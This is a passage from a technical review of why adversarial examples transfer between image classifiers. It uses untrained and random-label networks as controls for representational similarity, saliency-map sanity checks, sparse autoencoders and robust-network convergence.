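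Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the task would produce, and that this classifier changes little from one training sample to another because it generalises. The second claim fails for random labels because a linear classifier fitted to them doesn't generalise. Umar and Laio's formula gives a correlation of zero between two such classifiers when their training data are separate. But when two networks are trained on the same images with the same random labels, the fitted linear classifier is the same for both, so this explanation still predicts some transfer.

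*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies all the directions that fool a network at a given image. It reports that adversarial examples fill a connected region with about 25 dimensions, and that regions with more dimensions are more likely to intersect those of another network. Any direction in the overlap between two networks' regions fools both networks.

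Having many adversarial directions isn't enough to make two networks' adversarial subspaces overlap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and two random 25-dimensional subspaces of that space meet only at zero. A direction in one, projected onto the other, keeps only about √(25/3,072), or 9%, of its length. Common subspaces therefore don't fully explain transfer, because any substantial overlap itself needs a cause.

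Transfer between random-label networks could come from the images. Photographs vary mostly along a limited number of axes, and the networks could be most sensitive along those axes whatever their labels. If two networks' gradients lay in the same 25 dimensions but were otherwise unrelated, their typical cosine would be 1/√25 = 0.2, compared with 0.018 for unrelated gradients across all pixel dimensions. A perturbation made on one network would then affect the other about eleven times as strongly as pixel noise of the same length.

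But the effect would help the attacker about as often as it hurt. A small exception arises because an attack pushes an image away from the network's current answer. Suppose two linear two-class networks both classify images by brightness, with opposite signs, and both place their boundary at average brightness. Moving a bright image towards the average then makes both less certain. The two attacks point in the same direction when the networks share a single axis, but with 25 equally important axes the average cosine between them is only about 0.026. A common subspace could thus raise transfer between independent labellings above the noise level, but most of the rise would disappear if we compared each perturbation with its reverse.

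### Architecture, data and starting weights

He, Katsman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, tried to split perturbations according to their cause. They treat a perturbation as a sum of three parts:

δ = δ_architecture + δ_data + δ_initialisation

Averaging over networks trained from different starting weights should cancel the part of an adversarial perturbation that comes from initialisation. He and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They attacked the first to get a perturbation δ, and attacked the average output of the other nine to estimate the part common to all ten. They then subtracted δ's projection onto the common part and took the remainder as the initialisation part. They tested each part on five further ResNet-18 networks by counting the images whose predicted class changed.

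| Perturbation | Network under attack | Five unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, δ | 68.3% | 46.7% |
| Common part | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Initialisation part | 60.2% | 20.3% |

The initialisation part worked nearly as well as the full perturbation on the network that produced it, but much less well on the others. In He and colleagues' figures, it is also about 3.4 times as long as the common part, so the common part accounts for only about 8% of the perturbation's squared length. An ordinary perturbation is about 74 degrees from the direction that transfers best.

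We can use this to estimate how similar two of these networks are. If attacking the average of nine networks amounts to averaging their nine perturbations, the cosine between any two of those perturbations is about 0.14. This estimate is rough but well above the chance value of 0.018, so the networks do seem to share a direction, though it makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

To separate the effect of architecture from that of data, He and colleagues repeated the procedure with four network designs. They attacked several copies of one design, then removed the part of the attack that also worked on the other three (the data part). The remainder changed the answers of unseen networks of the same design on 37% to 45% of images, and those of other designs on 26% to 30%. The data part changed answers on 55% to 64% of images, with about equal success on the same design and on others.

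The networks in these experiments trained for only ten epochs, and without a random-noise control we can't tell how much of the 20.3% in the table reflects a common weakness. The larger problem for our question is that "data" covers both images and labels. Every network was trained on the correct labels, so δ_data could come from the statistics of the photographs, from how the labels relate to them, or from both.

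Random labels could help separate how much of this common part comes from the images and how much from the labels. If we repeated the procedure with networks trained on the same random labels, the common part would reflect both the images and those labels. If each network were trained on independent random labels, it would reflect only the images, but we would have to average the networks' margins instead of their class scores.

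In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separate similar factors in a much larger comparison, using networks that detect deepfakes (faces that AI has altered or generated). They trained 60 detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pre-training (recognising ImageNet objects or telling people's faces apart) and five training sets. For each detector, they perturbed 2,000 fake images by up to 8/255 to make it classify them as real, then tested those images on all the other detectors.

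The experiments used AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that looks for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the transfer rate when the other factors stayed the same.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with transformations |
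|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pre-training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training set | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Transfer averaged 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack, so all but the smallest of these effects are large by comparison. Their order changes with the attack, so neither architecture nor data consistently has the larger effect.

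The effect of pre-training survived further training on a different task. Two detectors with the same architecture and pre-training presumably started from the same stored weights, which could explain part of the effect. But Mamede and colleagues averaged over 870 combinations of architecture and training set, and in 750 of these the two detectors had different architectures and could not have shared weights. Most of the effect must come from something else about the earlier task.

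We can't say whether its images or its labels are responsible, because the two kinds of pre-training differed in both. Pre-training on the same photographs with random labels would help separate their effects. Each combination also had only one training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

Adversarial examples can also transfer from neural networks to other kinds of classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked a VGG16 network and gave the perturbed CIFAR-10 images to classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients, which are hand-designed features that record how many edges run in each direction in each small area of an image. A perturbation of 4/255 lowered the accuracy of the four simpler classifiers by between 16.6% and 59.1% relative to its original value, compared with 14.4% for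 AlexNet, a neural network.

The result seems to favour an explanation based on the images, because perturbations that exploited something peculiar to learned layers should not have worked after this conversion to edge counts. But Hsain and colleagues had no random-noise control, and they tested the classifiers on perturbed versions of the images used to train them. One classifier labels an image by a vote of its three nearest neighbours, which for an unaltered training image include the image itself. Any change that moved the image far enough, adversarial or not, would remove that vote.

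A perturbation made on a VGG16 trained on random labels would be a useful control. If it lowered accuracy as much as one made on a VGG16 trained on true labels, the damage would probably be general and have little to do with features that predict the class.

### Common updates during training

Another explanation is that two networks receive similar updates early in training. If these updates are large compared with the starting weights, they can turn both networks' gradients towards a common direction, as BenShmuel's measurements suggest. This can explain transfer at the end of training only if later updates preserve that direction.

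A standard approximation for very wide networks describes the whole of training in these terms. It uses the same k(x, xᵢ) as Allerbo and Schön's calculation, the effect that a correction at training image xᵢ has on the output at x. As a network gets wider, k depends less and less on the random starting weights and stays nearly constant during training. For a network that starts with an output of zero and fits its labels under a squared-error loss,

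f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where c = K⁻¹y

Here K is the table of k for all pairs of training images, and y is the list of labels. The input gradient is

∇ₓf(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ ∇ₓk(x, xᵢ)

The starting weights no longer appear in the formula, so two very wide networks with the same architecture, images and labels would have the same gradient at every image, and every adversarial example would transfer between them. The formula doesn't require the labels to be meaningful, so the same should hold when both networks are trained on the same random labels. If each network is trained on its own independent random labels, the two lists of coefficients are unrelated, and the average dot product of the gradients is zero.

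This prediction fits real networks poorly when the labels are random. Networks with identical gradients everywhere would give nearly identical answers to new images, but the 20 convolutional networks that learned the same random labels disagreed widely on test images, even though they agreed on their training images. Some of this disagreement could arise because a network whose initial outputs aren't exactly zero keeps a remnant of its starting function. More likely, networks of ordinary width move too far from their starting weights for the approximation to hold. The approximation may work better for true labels, where different networks do give similar answers.

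At any width, the two networks' updates can agree in direction only to the extent that their labelled data agree. With true labels, the data agree from the first step. If the networks share a random labelling, their data agree only once both have trained on some of the same images, and if their labellings are independent, the data never agree.

### Robust networks transfer better

Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small perturbations, produces networks that are good sources of transferable adversarial examples. We might expect them to be poor sources if transfer came only from non-robust features, because adversarial training should reduce a network's reliance on those features.

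Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. For the main test, they made perturbations of up to 16/255 on four small networks of each kind and applied them to eight larger ones. The table gives the larger networks' accuracy on the perturbed ImageNet photographs, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

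| Source of the perturbation | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Awad and colleagues included images that the targets misclassified even without an attack. But within each column, attacks from robust sources caused more errors, and the difference was much larger for robust targets.

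*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests how to reconcile this with non-robust features. It proposes that the non-robust features ordinary networks respond to are small patterns that usually belong to larger, more recognisable ones, as the texture of fur belongs to the shape of an animal. A robust network ignores the small pattern on its own, so an attack on it has to alter the larger one, which alters many of the small patterns too. On this view, a robust network's perturbations can fool ordinary networks even if those networks have learned different non-robust features.

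In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, published in July 2026, Wang and colleagues compared networks' input gradients. For each pixel value, they recorded whether increasing it would raise the loss, lower it or make almost no difference, then computed the cosine similarity between two networks' maps of these signs. Four ordinary ImageNet networks had almost no similarity to one another. Four robust networks with similarly varied designs had positive similarity in every pair. The similarity between an ordinary and a robust network was close to zero.

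Transfer followed the same pattern. With a budget of 4/255, PGD perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary networks on only 1.4% to 3.6% of images. Among the robust networks, transferred attacks succeeded about 10% to 32% as often as direct attacks on the same targets.

### Does training alone align sensitivities?

The four ordinary networks were all trained on correctly labeled ImageNet photographs. If fitting data were enough to make networks sensitive to the same pixel changes, these four should have had clearly similar sensitivities. Wang and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the simplest version of that idea. It also casts doubt on Ilyas and colleagues' third premise, that any two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

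Ordinary networks could have something in common even if the similarity between their gradients looks like zero. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the cosine similarity between unrelated gradients is typically about 0.0026 in size. A similarity of 0.01 would look like zero but be about four times that, and it would be hard to attribute to chance over the 100 images that Wang and colleagues averaged. It would still be too weak to matter much in practice. A perturbation of 4/255 made on one network would affect another about as much as a perturbation of 0.04/255 made directly on that second network, which is consistent with transfer rates of a few per cent.

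Small common effects could also explain why the relabelled-image experiments succeed while single attacks fail. In Wang and colleagues' tests, plain PGD perturbations made on ResNet-50 never caused the other networks to predict a chosen wrong class, even at 16/255. This is surprising if the perturbations add features of the target class that all networks use. However, a pattern too weak to change one prediction can still be learnable when it appears in thousands of training images, always with the same label. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments may therefore show that different networks can learn to use the same non-robust features, but not that they normally rely on them to the same degree.

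The four ordinary networks also all had different architectures. He et al. and Crawford et al. found much clearer signs of shared weaknesses among networks with the same architecture that differed only in their starting weights, though they used CIFAR-10 and different measures. A shared architecture isn't enough for transfer either. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and those made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. The best reading of these results is that true-label training aligns networks when their architectures and training methods are also similar, and that adversarial training aligns them even when their architectures differ.

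Wang and colleagues didn't include untrained or random-label networks in their comparison, so it can't show how much of the alignment within one architecture depends on correct labels. If correct labels produce so little alignment between different architectures, random labels are unlikely to produce more, so an experiment is most likely to find an effect by comparing several networks of the same architecture. Adversarial training on random labels would also be informative, because it would show whether robust networks align when there are no useful features, robust or non-robust, for them to learn.

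### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations' predictions for pairs of networks with the same architecture and training images but different starting weights. "Transfer" means a larger effect on new images than random noise of the same size has. The predictions are inferred from each explanation's premises, and only those for true-label pairs have been tested directly.

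The explanations differ most in the column for a shared random labelling. The explanation based on useful non-robust features predicts almost no transfer there, while the wide-network approximation predicts nearly complete transfer. For independent labellings, none of the explanations gives a reason to expect strong transfer in a consistent direction. If an experiment found such transfer, the cause would have to lie in the images or the architecture, in a way these explanations don't yet describe.

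| Explanation | Untrained | Random labels, independent | Random labels, shared | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful non-robust features | none | none | little, from chance patterns in the training set | yes, often to the same wrong class |
| Resemblance to one linear classifier | none | none on average | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity to the same image axes | little, unless the architecture restricts gradients | some, mostly without a consistent direction | some, more consistent if the labels align the signs | yes |
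| Architecture-specific weaknesses | no consistent direction | possible, but only within one architecture | possible, but only within one architecture | yes, stronger within one architecture |
| Common early updates | none | none on average | grows as both networks train on the same images | yes, from the first steps |
| Wide-network approximation | none | none on average | nearly complete | nearly complete |

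## What this means for comparing models

Researchers often conclude that two models learned the same thing because their representations are similar. Untrained networks and networks trained on random labels show that this conclusion can be wrong even when researchers measure the similarity correctly.

### From a high score to a shared lesson

To get from "these two models score as similar" to "they learned the same thing", we need at least four premises:

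1. Two networks that had learned nothing would score lower. A pair of untrained networks tests this.
2. Two networks that had fitted the same images with meaningless labels would score lower. A random-label pair with a shared labelling tests this.
3. The score doesn't come from different features that happen to occur together. Inverted images test this.
4. The result doesn't depend on one dataset or one measure. Repeating the comparison with others tests this.

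If a premise is false, the two models may still have learned the same thing, but the score is no longer evidence that they did. For example, a CKA of 0.95 between two trained first layers is weak evidence if untrained first layers also score 0.95.

The baseline has to use the same measure, layer and images as the comparison, because untrained networks can be nearly identical on one measure and unrelated on another.

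### An example with invented scores

Suppose we train several networks with the same architecture in each condition and compare a late layer on new images. The scores below are invented to show the reasoning.

| Pair of networks | Average CKA (invented) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 |
| Random-label, shared labelling | 0.45 |
| True-label | 0.80 |

The true-label pair scores 0.20 higher than the untrained pair, so ordinary training makes the layer more alike in the two networks on these images. We can't tell from this difference whether the labels had to be correct.

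The random-label pair scores 0.15 lower than the untrained pair, so fitting arbitrary labels makes the networks less similar. Fitting data alone therefore can't explain the 0.20.

The remaining gap of 0.35 between true and random labels is the evidence that meaningful labels matter, but only if the two groups of networks had the same data augmentation and similar training times and weight scales. A study without random-label networks would have found only the 0.20 and underestimated how much the correct labels contribute.

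If the random-label pair had scored 0.78, we would instead conclude that learning any shared set of labels produces nearly as much similarity as learning the true ones. We would then need another group of networks, trained on independent labellings, to find out whether the networks had to share labels at all.

During training, networks may lose the structure that untrained networks share and acquire a different shared structure. Mahner and colleagues found something like this, since the patterns shared by their untrained networks mostly differed from those shared by their trained ones. The untrained score is three quarters of the true-label score, but this doesn't show that three quarters of the similarity was there before training.

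We can check by comparing the trained networks with the untrained ones directly. CKA is a cosine between two tables of image similarities, so we can average the tables of many untrained networks, call the result U, and remove from each trained network's table the part that is proportional to U. If c_AB is the CKA between trained networks A and B, and c_AU and c_BU are their cosines with U, the CKA that remains is

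(c_AB − c_AU · c_BU) / √[(1 − c_AU²)(1 − c_BU²)]

Suppose two trained networks have a CKA of 0.80. If both have a cosine of 0.3 with U, controlling for U lowers the CKA only to 0.78, so almost none of the similarity is left over from the untrained state. If both have a cosine of 0.8 with U, controlling for U lowers the CKA to 0.44.

### Saliency maps and random labels

Researchers have used the same controls to test explanations of what a network has learned. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that if a method produces nearly the same map for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing about the classes, the map can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

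The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. For an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, it did this in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layer. The saliency maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

For the second test, the researchers trained small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, with shuffled labels. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but were at chance on new ones. The researchers then made saliency maps of the same test images with these networks and with networks trained on the true labels.

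| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | takes the input gradient of a class score | large change |
| SmoothGrad | averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image | large change |
| GradCAM | combines the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their gradients | map becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | computes the gradient but drops negative values at each ReLU | visible change, but most of the digit is still marked as relevant |
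| Gradient times input | multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | signs change, but the object's shape remains |
| Integrated gradients | averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the pixel values | signs change, but the object's shape remains |

Guided Backpropagation therefore responded to random labels, although it had not responded to random weights. But Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone who saw only the new maps could still take them for sensible explanations. The same is true of the last two methods in the table.

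Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. Randomising the top layers of Inception v3 reduced it almost to zero for integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the maps still looked similar when the signs were ignored. So the maps highlighted similar pixels as important, but differed on whether brightening those pixels would raise or lower the score.

On images with an empty background, this kind of agreement is almost guaranteed. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are zero, as is roughly the case for handwritten digits, and we multiply the image by two unrelated gradients. Both resulting maps are zero on the background. Even if the sizes of their other values are unrelated, the maps have a rank correlation of about 0.98 when we ignore signs, entirely because of the digit's shape. When we keep the signs, the correlation is about zero.

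Convolutional networks can also produce recognisable maps without any multiplication by the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter's weights over nearby positions where the ReLU is on. In a flat region, the ReLU is on everywhere or off everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, it is on at some positions and off at others, so the gradient changes. Object edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random.

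Two convolutional networks may also have unusual input gradients in the same places just because both respond to edges. If we compared only the sizes of their gradients, we could mistake this similarity for something they had learned.

### When the task hides the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of comparing saliency maps from trained and untrained networks depends on the task. An MNIST image, for example, contains only a digit. If an untrained network responds to the digit at all, faithful maps of the untrained and trained networks will both highlight it. The two maps can then be similar even though the method is working correctly.

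They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to test it. To account for this, they propose comparing the maps over a range of tasks. If S(x; M_t) is the map for image x from a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map from an untrained network, the effect of training on the map is

Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

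where P(t | x) is the probability that the image comes from task t.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that an untrained one wouldn't single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
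- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two gave the pair its label. A ResNet18 learned this task with about 77% accuracy.

On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps clearly differed between trained and untrained networks. In the tasks with two objects, they highlighted the object that determined the label. The ordinary gradient also passed the test, so the results are no reason to prefer either method.

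Yona and Greenfeld's objection seems to apply to the random-label test too, though they didn't repeat that test. A network that memorises random labels for MNIST has to tell individual images apart, and it has only the strokes of the digit to go on. A saliency map that marks the whole digit may therefore be accurate for such a network.

However, they accept that an explanation must depend on the model it explains. Their results also don't overturn the finding that Guided Backpropagation maps for ordinary ImageNet photographs barely changed when the weights were randomized. For such images, a plausible map is still weak evidence about what the network learned, whether or not the method works elsewhere.

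The task with added shapes suggests another control for comparing networks. We could train two networks on the same images with equally meaningful labels, using digit labels for one network and shape labels for the other. If their representations were as similar as those of two digit networks, the similarity wouldn't depend on having learned the same task. Random labels can't test this because they have no meaning.

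### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem has appeared in research on language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of activations in every layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to break these activations into simpler parts. It approximates an activation list x as

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

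where each dⱼ is a fixed direction and almost all the strengths zⱼ are zero for any given token. Each part j is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a recognisable concept, such as legal language.

There are far too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers often automate the work. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation of it. A model then uses the explanation to judge which marked tokens in other passages activate the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

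In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of the same models. Some versions had the original untrained weights. In others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes including the embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token). As a control, they used a trained model in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random embedding, so the model's input no longer identified the words.

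The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smaller models.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, they still responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent in a randomised model that is active only for the word "serendipitous" is easy to explain, so it scores well even though the model has learned nothing about the word.

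A random network can preserve structure like this because the text already contains it. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active parts, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives WDz, a sum of the same active parts along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but left open whether preserving structure or adding this apparent sparsity matters more in transformers.

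The overlap has exceptions. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues (2023) found clearly different scores for trained and random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) also found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that individual words are both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

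Critics have mostly disputed how much the result implies. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Karvonen and another interpretability researcher, Sam Marks, thought the results were valid but partly due to the automated scoring. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga lists the paper among the reasons for a wider loss of confidence in the method, but notes that not all its results are negative. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores aren't enough to show that a latent reflects something the model learned, and their results on token variety support this.

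The finding also matters when researchers match latents between two models. If two untrained models use the same tokens, each could yield a latent for "serendipitous", and both latents would be active at exactly the same places in any text. Researchers who match latents by when they are active could then wrongly conclude that the models had learned the same concept. This is an inference from the single-token latents, but comparing two untrained models would test it easily.

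Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either the directions dⱼ or the weights that determine when each latent is active, and trained the rest. In another version, they let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. They tested these autoencoders mainly on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

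| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing particular facts by changing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with movable directions is only partly random, because training can still change those directions a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only 0.02. The versions with completely fixed parts are therefore the stricter controls.

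Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, with one finding only 3. The fourth design recovered 99.9%, so the failure is avoidable, but the designs that failed could not be identified from explained variance alone.

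None of these experiments includes a language model trained on the equivalent of random labels, for example one trained to memorise a randomly assigned next token for each passage. Without such a model, we can't tell whether the more varied latents in trained models require meaningful text or would appear after any long training.

### Do robust networks converge?

The strongest claims that networks learn the same thing concern robust networks. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues found that ImageNet networks with different architectures became more alike as their robustness increased, even on inverted images. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. If so, researchers could study one robust network and expect the findings to hold for others.

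The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric. This seems to fit the transfer results of Wang and colleagues, in which adversarial examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one more often than the reverse.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich retested the claim in October 2025 with three datasets and four measures of representational similarity. They used ordinary networks and networks trained to resist perturbations of increasing size. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures, so the original result wasn't specific to CKA.

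On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the pattern was much weaker, and only the nearest-neighbour measure still had a statistically significant correlation with robustness. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. Robust networks may therefore become more alike in which changes to an image affect them, without always representing ordinary images more similarly.

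As networks became more robust, their predictions on ordinary images agreed less often, and the agreement was well below the maximum that their accuracies allowed. Their predictions agreed more on inverted images.

Some of the fall in agreement could come from lower accuracy, because adversarial training usually makes a network worse on unaltered images. If two networks are each right on 76% of images and their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 58%. At 60% accuracy, they agree on about 36%. These accuracies are only illustrative, but they show why we should compare agreement with the level accuracy alone would produce, as well as with the maximum.

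Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich also tested whether the networks disagreed on the images they represented differently, and found that they did not. For the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four similarity measures were higher on images where the networks' predictions differed. The nearest-neighbour measure was slightly lower, by less than one neighbour out of ten.

The researchers therefore examined the final layer, the classifier that converts the representation into class scores. They replaced it in each robust network and trained the new classifier for 30 epochs, keeping all other weights fixed. The new classifiers agreed with each other more often than the original classifiers of either robust or ordinary networks did, except in pairs that included a ResNet18, whose new classifier performed poorly. The new classifiers were also less accurate than the originals, so higher accuracy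 can't explain the increase in agreement.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge, because the layers below them settled late in training. Another possible reason is that training a linear classifier on a fixed representation with the usual loss is a convex problem, so different runs can't get stuck in different local minima. Retraining therefore removes a source of disagreement whatever the representations are like. To see how much the similarity of the representations matters, we could also train new classifiers on untrained and random-label networks and compare pairs with similar accuracy.

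The universality claim therefore holds only in part. Robust networks become more alike under inversion, but neither their ordinary representations nor their predictions converge consistently. We also don't know whether the convergence depends on correct labels, because both studies compared networks trained on true labels. Adversarial training might push networks towards similar representations simply by limiting how strongly they can respond to small changes in the input.

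### Testing the measures themselves

Random labels can also help test similarity measures. In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues checked how well each of 24 measures grouped networks by the share of random labels in their training data. A perfect measure scores 1 and an uninformative one about 0.29.

The table gives results for three examples: a network that classifies Flickr images from the links between them, the language model BERT trained to judge film reviews, and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs.

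| Measure | Flickr network | BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Difference in the length of the average representation | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Difference in how closely representations point towards their average | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The last two measures reduce each network to a single number and compare those numbers. Yet one of them separated the image networks perfectly, and the other separated the BERT models far better than CKA did. Two networks can have average representations of equal length and still represent every image differently. A high score on this test therefore shows that a measure can detect how much of the training data was random, but not that networks in the same group share a representation.

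For BERT, the groups differed in how many labels they had to learn as well as in whether the labels made sense. The researchers drew random labels from a new set of five, while the true labels were only "positive" and "negative". This difference in number could also help a measure separate the groups.

Each training run of the Flickr network used its own random labels, which makes this one of the few experiments with independent labellings. But the researchers excluded each item's true label when assigning its random one. With seven classes, this exclusion is a weak clue to the true class, and networks with separate labellings could all learn from it which class to avoid. A random labelling carries no information about the true class only if it includes the correct label as often as any other.

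### Transfer as a yardstick

Transfer has some advantages as a measure of similarity. It doesn't require matching layers or neurons, and it reflects how networks respond to changes in an image. Unlike CKA, net transfer should also be close to zero for untrained fully connected networks, so a clearly positive result would be harder to explain by architecture alone.

Transfer and representational similarity do not seem to measure the same thing. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested 20 convolutional networks with 14 variants of common attacks and found no consistent correlation between transfer and CKA, a measure of representational similarity. Some of the smaller networks seemed to show a correlation, but it disappeared on closer analysis.

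This appears to conflict with *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, which found more transfer between models with more similar representations. But Klause and Bunzel's CKA scores varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57. Each score averaged over all pairs of layers, including pairs of an early layer in one network and a late layer in the other. They also tried a score that used only layers at similar depths. It ranged more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75, but the results were much the same.

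Transfer rates varied even less for most attacks. Many succeeded on 92% to 94% of transferred images, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The success rate of PGD without a target class averaged 46% and varied considerably between networks.

These high transfer rates are also hard to reconcile with using transfer to measure similarity. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the networks they were made for, so it appears that many worked better on other networks. If the rates were similarity scores, a network would be more similar to other networks than to itself. The study also had no random-noise control.

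Klause and Bunzel found that a decision tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions, could predict some transfer rates. Its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate 96% of the time for targeted black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, and 91% of the time for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks. For white-box attacks, which use the gradients, the figure was only about 3%.

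But the tree received each network's layer count as well as the similarity between the networks. The researchers also split the data at random, so the same networks could appear in both the training and test sets. The tree could have used layer counts to identify a network and predict its usual error rate, without relying on similarity. Shuffling the similarity scores but not the layer counts would test this. A stricter test would hold out every pair that involves a particular network.

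Even with good controls, low transfer doesn't show that two networks learned different things. For example, transfer can be low between ordinary ImageNet networks with different architectures. High transfer is also ambiguous if the target network is fragile. Transfer is best used to measure shared vulnerability to a particular attack at a particular strength. Claims about shared features also need evidence from representations or gradients.
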